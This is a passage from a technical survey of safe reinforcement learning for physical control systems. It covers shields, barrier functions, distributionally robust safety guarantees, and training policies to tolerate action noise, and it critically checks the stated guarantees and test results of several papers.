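Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three simulated tasks, using a 95% confidence level and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action.

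In media streaming, the policy keeps a buffer of data from running empty. In the version with random safety effects, fast delivery usually raises a danger level that must stay at or below 20. In Colour Bomb Gridworld, a robot collects rewards on a 15 by 15 grid with bombs. It executes the commanded action with probability 90% and one of the other actions otherwise, a form of random replacement. One version allows contact with a bomb if the robot then reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for another step. The shield can enforce such rules by adding a record of progress on the rule to the state. In Pacman, the policy collects coins while a ghost chases it. A second version adds the same 10% error rate to Pacman's own moves.

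The Pacman shield ignores the coins because they do not affect safety. This leaves 4,624 states, whereas the full game has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Even so, taking 20,000 samples per state and action requires more than 90 million samples for each action.

Shields built from best estimates often missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes, although their policies frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the method could build them, but it could not do so with too few samples, most clearly in the version of Pacman with random errors. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields became less restrictive, and rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

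These tests are stronger evidence for the comparison with best estimates than for the guarantee. Four of the six tasks required a safety probability of only 50%. The other two required 95% and 99%, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were free of failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 6.4%. For strict limits, the guarantee therefore relies on the proof rather than on these tests.

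The proof covers sampling error but not the difference between the simulator and a real machine. An engineer could use real transitions instead, but would have to collect thousands of them in every state, including those next to the cliff. If the machine's noise is correlated in time, the samples would also violate the assumption that each state and action has one fixed distribution of next states.

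### Gaussian-process shields

A machine with continuous states almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so an engineer cannot count transitions from each state and has to use samples from nearby states instead. A Gaussian process does this by predicting a mean and a variance for every input, and the variance grows with distance from the data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup policy with a Gaussian process model that learns how the state changes after each action. Before every step, the shield makes the same check as model predictive shielding, but it surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid and requires the whole ellipsoid to pass.

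The shield computes the ellipsoids from formulas, without simulating random runs. Showing by simulation, with 99% confidence, that the risk of a step is at most 0.01% would require about 46,000 failure-free runs per decision. Evaluating the formulas is much faster, but it still took about 1.7 seconds for 20 steps of the backup policy on a task with four state variables, which is too slow for a controller that acts ten times per second.

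If each step has a risk of at most 0.01%, the total risk is at most 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. The paper therefore states guaranteed safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90. (It lists the step risk as 0.001%, but these guarantees correspond to 0.01%.) However, each ellipsoid covers the state at only one moment, while the theorem requires the whole recovery to succeed. Adding the risks over a 20-step recovery gives 0.2% per decision, which lowers the guarantee for 200 steps from 0.98 to 0.60.

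The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The engineer already has the backup policy and its terminal set. In the experiments, both came from the true equations of the system, so the dynamics were unknown only to the learned part.
- The disturbances have a known bound.
- The Gaussian process is calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty.
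- The predicted states are close to Gaussian. In tests on the first obstacle task, the predictions were detectably skewed at every step from the 12th to the 20th. Such tests also reveal little about the far tail, which determines a risk of 0.01%.

Calibration is hard to establish because the usual error bounds require a known limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how strongly the function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines SafeOpt, a method that tries only inputs that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. Users often replace SafeOpt's error bound with a rule of thumb. In tests on 100 random functions, the rule of thumb led to errors outside the bounds and to safety violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for a known limit on the norm "a severe limitation".

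Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Some runs failed early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data, but at the end of training there were no violations on any task. The shield also reduced rewards on some tasks. In one version of balancing a pole on a cart, the shielded policy scored 31 points on average, while an unshielded method scored 171 but let the pole fall in 19% of episodes.

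The largest task was controlling a hopping robot with 11 state variables. The backup policy kept the robot upright, earning exactly the 1,000 points available for doing so, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup policy and the size of its terminal set.

### Barriers learned with kernels

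A barrier function could remove the need for a backup policy. The bound for a known noise distribution uses the largest expected rise of the barrier in one step, and Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this rise from data. Their bound on the failure probability over T steps is

(η + cT)/ν,

which is the earlier barrier bound with the expected rise written as c, divided by ν, the lowest value of the barrier B in the failure set.

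To estimate the expected value of B after an action, the method takes a weighted average of B over the next states in the data. Samples with a similar state and action get more weight. A kernel, which is a function that measures similarity, determines the weights. This average is called a conditional mean embedding. The method then adds a margin for sampling error, equal to the norm of B times

(1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ)))/√N,

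where N is the number of samples and 1 − ζ is the confidence level. The margin is valid only if the true dynamics belong to the family of functions that the kernel can represent, which excludes noise with heavy tails.

During training, the method changes an action only when the system is already in the failure set. It then looks for the closest action that leads back out, using a linear model fitted to 500 recent transitions, with no bound on that model's error. It is therefore not a shield as defined in the earlier sections. A simulated four-legged robot spent 105,113 of its 600,000 training steps in the failure set. After training, the policies had no violations on the five largest tasks and earned more reward than four other learning methods on most of them. On a task where a car must climb a hill without backing up too far, the new method had the most violations of the five methods.

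Majumdar and colleagues state guaranteed safety probabilities between 0.572 and 0.972, but the theorem does not appear to support them. The larger tasks used N = 2,000 and ζ = 0.00001, for which the formula gives 0.13. For the kernel in the paper, the norm of B is at least its highest value, so the margin is at least 0.13ν. In safe states where B is close to zero, B can hardly decrease, so c must be about as large as the margin. Over 1,000 steps, cT is then about 130ν, and the bound on the failure probability is about 130, which gives no information because a probability cannot exceed 1.

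The paper's formula for c takes the minimum over all states, although the theorem needs a value that holds in every state. This would explain why the stated guarantees are so high. The implementation also replaces √(2 ln(1/ζ)), about 4.8, with √10, about 3.2, which lowers the confidence level from 99.999% to 99.3%. A run of 1,000 steps requires a margin of at most ν/1,000, and the method would need more than 30 million samples to achieve it.

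## Guarding against a whole family of noise distributions

Intervals built from samples protect a shield against sampling error, but they rely on the noise in operation having the same distribution as the noise in the data. An engineer who doubts this can choose an ambiguity set, which is a family of noise distributions, and require the guarantee to hold for every distribution in it. The robust MDPs of the previous section do this for the transition probabilities of a finite system. For a machine with continuous states, the set usually contains distributions of the noise itself.

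### A game over distributions

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, treats the problem as a game. At each step the controller picks a command, and an imaginary opponent who knows the command picks a noise distribution from the family. Chance then decides the noise value. The recursion for a known distribution then gains a minimum over distributions. For allowed states,

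V(x, n + 1) = max over u of min over μ of E_μ[V(x′, n)],

where V(x, n) is now the probability of staying allowed for n more steps that the controller can guarantee from state x, μ ranges over the family, and E_μ is the average when the noise has distribution μ. The distributionally robust safe set at level α consists of every state with V(x, H) ≥ α, where H is the horizon in steps.

If the family has only one distribution, taking the minimum changes nothing. If the family contains every distribution within a noise bound, the opponent can put all the probability on the most harmful value, and the recursion becomes the worst-case game.

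Yang assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. Because the opponent may choose a new distribution at every step, the recursion also works for dependent noise, as long as the distribution of the next noise value, given everything that has happened so far, always belongs to the family. This can require a very large family. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the next value can have a mean of 0.81, so the family would have to include distributions with a bias that large.

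### Mean, variance and the dual problem

Yang builds the family from an estimated mean and variance. The family contains every distribution on a given noise range whose mean lies within b of the estimated mean and whose average squared distance from the estimated mean is at most c times the estimated variance. The engineer sets b and c according to how much they trust the estimates.

Chebyshev's inequality illustrates the kind of guarantee possible for such a family. Whatever the distribution, a noise value lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². With the controller that recentres the state at every step, the next state equals the noise, and the system fails if that state is beyond ±1. If the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, these limits are four standard deviations from the mean, so the risk per step is at most 1/16, or 6.25%.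 For Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 0.006%.

At a risk of 6.25% per step, the certified probability of surviving ten steps is only 52%. To limit the risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, the allowed set would have to extend to about ±79, compared with ±1.10 for Gaussian noise. Knowing the noise's range can help far more than a better estimate of its variance, because the risk is zero if the noise never exceeds 0.9.

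Running the recursion requires finding the opponent's best distribution, which could have any shape. Yang avoids searching over shapes by solving the dual problem, which is to find a quadratic function of the noise that never exceeds the safety probability V(x′, n). The average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, so this average is a lower bound on the safety probability for every distribution in the family.

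In the recentring example, with one step left, safety is 1 for noise w between −1 and 1 and 0 beyond. The quadratic 1 − w² never exceeds the safety value, and because w² averages 0.0625, the quadratic averages 93.75%. The opponent can get arbitrarily close to this lower limit by choosing noise that is nearly always 0 and lands just outside each edge with a probability of almost 1/32, so the limit can't be improved. Yang proves that the best quadratic always matches the opponent's optimal value when the noise has a closed and bounded range.

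The dual problem has only a few unknowns but one constraint for every possible noise value. In practice, the solver checks a grid of noise values and refines it where needed. Solving the dual this way avoids the search over distributions, but the computation needed for the recursion still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### The thermostat test

Yang tested the method on a simulated cooling system that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes, switching on or off every five minutes. The true noise was uniform with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. A conventional controller was designed to stay safe with probability 0.95 under a truncated normal distribution with half the true variance. Starting from 21 °C, it left the allowed range in 1,365 of 10,000 runs, while the distributionally robust controller left it in 5.

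The preprint mistakenly gives the robust controller's safety probability as 0.995, but 5 failures in 10,000 runs make it 0.9995. It also gives a noise range of about ±0.036 °C, but uniform noise with the stated variance has a range of ±0.43 °C.

The rule that both controllers used to save energy has a more serious problem. If every command and every noise value leads to a state in the safe set at level α, the rule lets the task controller choose freely. Otherwise, the safest policy takes over. Yang states that under this rule the system always remains in a state from which it is safe with probability at least α, but the proof assumes that what holds on average over next states also holds for each of them.

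The rule can fail when the robot takes a risk repeatedly. Suppose a robot can wait in a shelter without risk or step out onto a ledge, and returning from the ledge carries a 5% risk of a fall. Both places belong to the safe set at level 0.95, because a robot on the ledge can return and then stay in the shelter. The rule therefore lets the task controller leave the shelter repeatedly, and the robot's probability of surviving ten trips is only about 60%. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by deducting each risk from a budget for the whole run.

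The conventional thermostat might therefore have missed its 0.95 target even with the correct noise distribution. The test did not include that case, so it does not show how many of the 1,365 failures came from the wrong variance. It does show that the robust design had a large margin in this system. Yang attributes the margin to the fact that uniform noise is not the worst distribution in the family.

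### Which errors each family covers

Moment families limit the mean and variance of the noise. Many other families contain every distribution within some distance of a nominal one, usually a fitted model or the logged values themselves.

A total variation bound lets the opponent move a limited amount of probability anywhere. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) relates this family of distributions to a model from robust statistics in which a fixed fraction of the samples comes from an arbitrary source. The family suits random replacement of commands. If the actuator ignores the command on 0.1% of steps, the distribution of executed actions differs from the nominal one by at most 0.001 in total variation, whatever the actuator does on those steps.

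The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A family defined by a limit on this distance can include a distribution with a rare value far from the nominal model, if that value's probability times its distance is small enough. The ∞-Wasserstein distance replaces the average with the longest single move. Within a radius of 0.1, the opponent can shift every noise value by up to 0.1, but it can't move any probability further than that.

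The next table compares these families in the recentring example. The nominal noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, and each column describes a different true distribution. Each entry below the first row is the highest failure probability per step of any distribution in the smallest family that contains the true noise.

| | Standard deviation of 0.30 | Constant bias of 0.1 | Noise of exactly 2 on 0.1% of steps |
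|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.086% | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| Mean and variance | 9% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Total variation | 8.8% | 16% | 0.11% |
| Ordinary Wasserstein | 8.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| ∞-Wasserstein | 100% | 0.03% | 100% |

Total variation gives an exact answer for the rare fault but a very poor one for the bias, because a small shift changes the probability of almost every event. The ∞-Wasserstein distance handles the bias well, but including the rare fault requires a radius of about 1.2, which is larger than the distance from the centre to the edge.

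The wider Gaussian is even harder to handle with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The gap between its extreme values and those of the narrower Gaussian grows without limit, so no finite radius around a Gaussian includes one with a different standard deviation. Truncating both distributions at four standard deviations makes a radius of 0.2 sufficient.

An ∞-Wasserstein family therefore excludes rare values that lie far from anything in the nominal model. If a brake's logged gain errors all lie within 20% and the engineer allows another 10%, the family contains no distribution in which the brake fails completely, even once in a million steps, so a guarantee for this family does not cover such a fault.

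Another popular measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, has a similar gap. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains, it excludes every distribution that gives some probability to values that are impossible under the nominal model. If the nominal model consists of logged values, the opponent can only change how often each of them occurs. The certified risk would then be zero whenever none of the logged values causes a failure.

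*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) notes that Wasserstein families can shrink towards a single distribution as the number of samples grows, while moment families remain conservative. In the recentring example, the certified risk is still 6.25% per step even when the mean and variance are known exactly.

### Computing with Wasserstein families

*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves the same game with an ordinary Wasserstein family around logged noise values. Suppose a log contains the values −0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the recentring controller again fails beyond ±1. None of these values causes a failure. With a radius of 0.05, the opponent does best to shift probability from 0.6 to just past 1, a distance of 0.4. The radius lets it move a probability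 of 0.05/0.4 = 12.5%, half the weight of that value, so the certified risk is 12.5% per step.

The dual problem finds this number by setting a price λ on movement. For logged values wᵢ with probabilities pᵢ and a radius θ, the guaranteed safety is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λθ + Σ pᵢ min over w of [V(w) + λ|w − wᵢ|] },

where V(w) is the safety probability after noise w. For each logged value, the inner minimum weighs the harm the opponent could do against the price of the move. In the example the best price is 2.5, and the formula gives 0.875.

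In one test, a heater had to bring a room to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps while keeping it between 23 and 26 °C. The required probability was 90%. The researchers built controllers from 1 to 40 noise samples and repeated the test 100 times for each sample size. The robust controllers met the requirement in at least 99 of the 100 repeats at every sample size. Controllers that treated the samples as the exact distribution met it in 54 repeats with one sample and in 86 with 40.

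Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee this success rate, because the theorem assumes the family contains the true distribution. In several settings the family was probably too small to contain it. With 40 samples they used a radius of 0.005, but the Wasserstein distance between 40 such samples and the true distribution is typically about 0.012. The test therefore shows that a little robustness helps in this system even when the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

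For larger systems, a version of the earlier barrier bound replaces the recursion. It gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe and must hold for every distribution in the family. The certified probability is the function's starting value minus the number of steps times its largest expected fall per step. In a test with one state variable, a starting value of 0.96 and a fall of 0.0015 per step gave a guarantee of 90% over 40 steps. The controllers stayed safe in 99.3% of 10,000 simulated runs with a radius of 0.1, and in 91.8% with a radius of 0.01. Here, too, the theorem did not apply, because the nominal distribution consisted of five samples, and no five samples can come within 0.1 of the true distribution, which is continuous and spread over a range of 5.

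### Filters based on quantiles

The filter of Teuwen and colleagues relies only on noise quantiles, not on distances between distributions. For a straight edge, it finds the perpendicular push towards the edge that the noise exceeds with probability at most δ. It then requires the predicted next state to be at least that far inside the edge. To cover several obstacles, it divides δ among them.

If the distribution is unknown, the filter uses one of the largest logged pushes instead. A binomial calculation determines which one, so that with the chosen confidence it is at least as large as the true quantile. This works for any distribution, including those with heavy tails, but the log must be long enough. If pushes of a certain size or larger occur with probability δ, the probability that a log of D independent values contains none of them is (1 − δ)^D. For a corridor with two walls, a total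 risk of 1% over 1,000 steps and a confidence of 99%, the filter needs more than a million logged values. At ten per second, collecting them takes about 29 hours.

Teuwen and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot in a narrow corridor, with a task policy designed to steer towards a wall. When they allowed a 10% risk over 20 steps and gave the filter 108,430 noise samples, 3.8% of 500 runs failed. Each decision took 1.3 milliseconds on average. Of the two sample-based filters by Mestres and colleagues, one had no failures but needed 390 milliseconds per decision, and the other took about half an hour. In further tests with two heavy-tailed distributions, the failure rate rose towards the permitted 10% as the number of samples grew, as expected, because the filter becomes less cautious with more data.

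The filter makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it assumes the noise stays the same after the engineer records the log. A Wasserstein radius can allow for a later change, such as a new payload, which no amount of old data would reveal.

### A gatekeeper for uncertain distributions

The methods so far need either a recursion over all states or a suitable barrier function. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by extending gatekeeper, a shield that searches for the latest time it can safely switch to a backup policy. For each possible switching time, the extended version simulates many runs with noise drawn from the nominal model, whereas the original simulates only one run.

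Each simulated run gets a score H, which is the smaller of two margins. The first is the smallest margin to the failure set during the run, and the second is the margin by which the run ends inside the backup's terminal set. A negative score means failure. A run's noise sequence may also include errors in the perceived positions of obstacles.

To allow for a wrong noise model, the shield uses an ∞-Wasserstein family of radius β around the nominal distribution of whole noise sequences. Let L be the most that H can change per unit of change in the noise sequence. The shield then counts every run with H ≤ Lβ as a failure, including runs that stayed safe by a small margin. This is enough because

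P(H < 0 under the true noise) ≤ P(H ≤ Lβ under the nominal noise).

The definition of the family lets the proof pair every true noise sequence with a nominal sequence at most β away. If the true sequence causes a failure, its score is below zero, so the score of the paired nominal sequence is at most Lβ. Scores this low are therefore at least as likely under the nominal model as failures are under the true noise. The shield does not need to find the worst distribution or sample from it.

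At each decision, the shield

1. simulates N runs for each of M possible switching times,
2. counts the runs with H ≤ Lβ,
3. computes an upper binomial limit on the probability of such a run, with a confidence level that allows for all M tests, and
4. chooses the latest switching time whose limit is low enough, or keeps its previous plan if none qualifies.

If ε is the total permitted risk and the backup itself may leave its terminal set with probability α, the limit in the last step is (ε − α)/(1 − α). Suppose ε is 10%, α is 5%, and the shield tests 50 switching times with 1,000 runs each at 90% confidence. The limit is then about 5.3%, and the shield accepts a switching time only if at most about 33 of its runs fail, compared with an average of 53 at the permitted rate.

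Cherenson and colleagues first checked single decisions against 10,000 longer simulations for each switching time. At 90% confidence, at least 90% of the chosen switching times should meet the risk limit, and between 94% and 100% did, depending on the settings.

### Tests on a vehicle, a racing car and a fighter jet

The main comparison used a simulated vehicle that could not drive slower than 9 m/s and had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. Its actuators had random gain errors, and further errors grew with its speed. The backup policy slowed down and drove in circles. From 25 random starting states, Cherenson and colleagues obtained these results:

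| Method | Safe runs | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust gatekeeper | 96% | 20 ms |
| Wasserstein tube planner | 28% | 7,326 ms |
| Distributionally robust barrier filter | 16% | 26 ms |
| Original gatekeeper | 16% | 15 ms |
| Statistical model predictive shielding | 4% | 10 ms |

For the tube planner and the barrier filter, a run also counted as unsafe if the solver found no permitted command, so their figures don't measure how often the vehicle would have crashed. The tube planner also had to use a linear approximation of the vehicle. The new method failed in one of 25 runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as 20% at 95% confidence, but its lead over the other methods is too large to be due to chance.

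The test also satisfied the theorem's main assumption by construction. The researchers created the nominal noise by moving each true noise sample a distance β in a random direction, so the true distribution was certain to lie within the radius. This is a fair test of the method, but it gives no evidence that an engineer could choose a suitable radius for a real vehicle.

The other two tests used hand-made backup controllers with no certification, so the guarantee covered only the simulated horizon. For a racing car on the Barcelona circuit, that horizon was half a second. The backup followed the middle of the track at 6 m/s, while the policy drove at more than 50 m/s. When the shield used the exact noise distribution, the car completed 94% of 50 half laps with the shield and 92% without it, a difference of one run. In a second setting, the true noise depended on the last five commands, but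 the shield's model used only the current one. Here the shield counted every simulated run that came within half a metre of the track edge as a failure. The shield raised the share of completed half laps from 76% to 92%, and the backup was in control only 2.3% of the time.

In the third test, a simulated F-16 flew through a narrow canyon, as low and as fast as possible. The policy followed a path planned with a simple model that ignored wind. The shield's backup climbed to just above the canyon walls. The aircraft got through safely in 40% of 50 runs without the shield and in 88% with it, while the average speed fell from 200 to 194 m/s.

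### A guarantee for each decision

In the F-16 test, the permitted risk was 5%, yet 12% of the runs failed. The missing certificate for the backup may explain part of the difference, but even with one, the theorem would not have guaranteed a 5% limit for the whole flight, because it covers each decision separately and the shield made a new decision every third of a second. Cherenson and colleagues point out that the statistical uncertainty accumulates with each decision.

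In their tests with the slower vehicle, for example, 12% of runs were unsafe or left the shield without a solution when the radius was small and the permitted risk was 5% per decision. The figure was 20% at a permitted risk of 10% and 88% at 50%. These percentages are rough. When the researchers ran one combination of settings twice, 88% of runs were safe the first time and 92% the second.

An engineer can obtain a guarantee for the whole run by dividing the permitted risk and the permitted statistical error among the decisions. To keep each total at 10% over 100 decisions, each decision is allowed 0.1% risk and 0.1% statistical error. Even with a perfect backup, the shield would then have to simulate about 10,800 runs with no failures for each of 50 switching times. The tests used 1,000 runs or fewer.

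### Where the radius comes from

The theorem assumes a given radius. When the radius is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter. A larger radius gives more protection but restricts the policy more. In the vehicle test, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

A given radius can cover less noise than it appears to, because it applies to the whole noise sequence. With Euclidean distance, a constant bias of 0.01 in one noise variable over 100 steps has a length of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so a radius of 0.1 covers a bias of only 0.01. The constant L is another assumption if the engineer estimates it from data. The researchers set it to 2 for the racing car based on 100 recorded laps.

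Statistical theory can supply a radius for an ordinary Wasserstein family from independent samples. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, argue that this is often impossible when the family describes a machine's state rather than its noise, because the state's distribution changes over time and a controller observes only one state at each moment. They instead use adaptive control, which estimates the effect of the modelling error during operation and compensates for it. This keeps the distribution of the true state within a calculable Wasserstein distance of the nominal one and requires no samples.

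*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) combines the two approaches, using adaptive control to find the radius for the machine and samples to find the radius for its surroundings. The adaptive method of Gahlawat and colleagues still requires the engineer to know in advance limits on the size of the modelling error and on how quickly it changes with the state.

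## Training policies to tolerate action noise

A shield has less to correct if the policy stays away from the edge of the safe set. Each handover to a backup policy adds to the risk of a run. If training reduced the handovers in a run from 50 to five, each could be ten times as risky without raising the total, and the engineer could test the backup with about 1,500 failure-free simulations instead of 15,000.

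However, training alone does not prove that a policy is safe. A learning algorithm raises the average reward over the states visited during training, so a policy that acts safely in common states may still act badly in a state it rarely visited.

### Counting viable actions

Heim and colleagues measure how much error a state tolerates by counting its viable actions or, if actions are continuous, by taking the size of the viable range.

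Suppose a car approaches a wall along a row of cells, and its speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and then moves. An action that results in speed v is viable if there are at least v + (v − 1) + … + 1 free cells in front of the car, because it can then still brake in time. The number of viable actions is:

| Free cells | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
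|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6–9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 or more | 3 | 3 | 3 |

States with a score of 0 lie outside the kernel. In states with a score of 1, the car has to brake. If the car executes one of the three actions at random on 10% of steps, and the controller otherwise picks a viable one, the probability of losing the ability to stop is 6.7% per step at a score of 1, 3.3% at a score of 2, and zero at a score of 3.

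The score accounts for only the next step, so a system that starts above a chosen score cannot always stay above it. Heim and colleagues write that it can do so indefinitely, which is true on the car's grid. But if a state has three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one, the score drops from 3 to 1 whichever of them the controller takes. To find a score that the controller can maintain, an engineer has to delete such states repeatedly, as when computing the kernel.

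Heim and Spröwitz show that the number of viable actions can matter more than the size of the viability kernel. They compared two models of a running leg, one with a straight spring and one with a sprung knee. Both have the same viability kernel, but the leg with the knee has 36% more viable combinations of state and landing angle. A suitable controller can keep the straight leg from falling when noise shifts the landing angle by up to about 10.75 degrees, compared with about 20 degrees for the leg with the knee.

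Heim and colleagues' learning algorithm estimates the score without a model. It gives each action the estimated score of the state it led to, or zero after a failure, and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the scores of untried actions. On the straight leg, about 40 of 500 trials (8%) ended in failure.

### Rewarding a policy for keeping its options open

In 2025, Massiani and colleagues described a way to get a similar effect from standard learning algorithms. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions:

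H = −Σ π(a | x) ln π(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability of action a in state x. The entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action, and ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. Many algorithms already reward entropy, mainly to encourage exploration. They maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αHₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ is the policy's entropy in the state at that step, γ is the discount factor, and the temperature α sets how much entropy is worth.

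A safe policy assigns zero probability to unviable actions, so its entropy in a state with k viable actions is at most ln k. On the car's grid, the limit is 1.10 for three viable actions, 0.69 for two and 0 for one. A policy that drives up to the wall therefore loses entropy, and this loss matters more at a higher temperature. Avoiding the wall completely would also reduce entropy, because the policy would have to rule out actions in earlier states. The best policy balances these losses by giving less probability to actions that lead sooner to heavily constrained states.

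Entropy also avoids a weakness of counting viable actions. Suppose a state has many viable actions, but most lead to states with only one. Adding up the counts along a path rewards the policy for all these actions, even if it never takes them. To earn entropy from them, the policy has to give them some probability, so it will sometimes reach the states they lead to.

Rewarding entropy during training works well with a shield that masks actions before the policy chooses. The mask leaves fewer actions near the edge of the safe set, which lowers the attainable entropy there, so training steers the policy away from the edge. If the shield instead corrects actions after the policy chooses, the policy can spread its probability over blocked actions as well, and training no longer has this effect unless it also penalises corrections.

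### Penalties and the most likely action

Without a shield, the learner does not know which actions are viable, so Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system enters the failure set. Earlier work had shown that a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe if there is no entropy reward. No finite penalty is enough once an entropy reward is added, because the best policy then gives every action a probability above zero.

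Their main theorem shows how close a penalty can get. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action below δ in every state of the kernel. It also brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy that uses only viable actions. According to the proof, the limit δ holds if

p > [c₁ + α(c₂ + ln(1/δ))] / c₃,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the rewards, the number of actions and the discount factor. The constant c₃ is the smallest discounted weight of the penalty after an unviable action.

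The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature, and it has to be larger if failure comes long after the mistake, because discounting shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty shrinks to about 8% of its original size if the crash comes 50 steps after the last chance to prevent it.

Risk adds up over the steps, so a long run can be unsafe even when δ is small. After training, the engineer should therefore run only the policy's most likely action in each state. Massiani and colleagues prove that this action is always viable once δ is small enough. Both results assume finitely many states and actions, and dynamics without noise.

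They have no such theorem for robustness to action noise. They do prove that the policy's expected total entropy never falls as the temperature rises, but this applies to the policy that samples its actions. A policy that always takes the most likely action has zero entropy. The evidence that this policy also stays far from failure comes from experiments.

### A fenced cliff, a pendulum and a hopping robot

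In a grid world used by Massiani and colleagues, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. A fence removes every move into the cliff, so the cells next to the cliff have three available moves instead of four. Each step gives a reward of -1. As the researchers raised the temperature, the most likely path ran further from the cliff and took longer. When they made entropy the only reward, an agent starting on the left headed for the top left corner and stayed away from the goal. Without the fence, large penalties gave similar paths, but raising the temperature at a fixed penalty eventually made the policy less safe.

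They measured failure rates on two simulated machines. The first was a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tilts beyond 90 degrees. The reward draws it towards a tilt of 40 degrees, which its motor is too weak to hold. They trained 25 policies at each temperature without noise, then ran the most likely actions with uniform noise added to every command. Commands range from −2 to 2. Each policy ran for 100 episodes, with these average failure rates:

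| Temperature | Noise up to ±0.4 | ±0.8 | ±1.2 | ±1.6 | ±2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 55% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 39% |

The policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, so they earned less reward.

The second machine was a one-legged hopping robot with commands between −1 and 1. With noise of up to ±0.5, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 failed in 69% of episodes, compared with 8% at 0.8 and 17% at 1.0. Policies trained at 1.0 failed in 11% of episodes even without noise. Results varied widely between training runs, and some policies trained at high temperatures stood still.

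These tests are good evidence that temperature affects tolerance to noise, but they include no other method of robust training. An engineer could also have moved the pendulum's target closer to upright. Engineers who already use an entropy reward and need a robust policy should avoid the common practice of lowering the temperature during training.

### Training against an opponent

An older approach puts the noise into training and makes it hostile. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues trained a policy together with an opponent that tries to minimise its reward. The opponent either replaces the policy's action with probability ρ or disturbs it, so that the system executes the blend

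(1 − ρ)u + ρū,

where u is the policy's command and ū is the opponent's. They relate replacement to sudden pushes, and blending to a steady force such as extra weight.

For replacement, they proved that alternating between the two players converges to the best policy against the worst opponent, provided every computation is exact. Their neural network version, which they call a heuristic, has no such guarantee. In the replacement version, it updated the policy ten times for each update of the opponent, with ρ = 0.1. On most of the simulated robots, it earned more reward than ordinary training, even without disturbances. On a pole-balancing task, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the opponent was too strong for the policy to learn the task at all.

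*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* later gave a more efficient algorithm for the replacement version. In the worst case, the number of samples it requires grows at the slowest possible rate.

Later experiments were less favourable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a separate opponent. They train a second value estimate, which assumes the most harmful disturbance within a bound at every future step, and improve the policy on both estimates at once. The table gives average rewards for a four-legged robot, the "ant", and a one-legged hopper:

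| Training | Ant, undisturbed | Ant, strongest attack | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 | 719 | 3,155 | 621 |
| With random noise | 5,330 | 2,130 | 2,887 | 778 |
| Tessler and colleagues | 705 | 56 | 2,865 | 806 |
| Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 2,853 | 3,618 | 914 |

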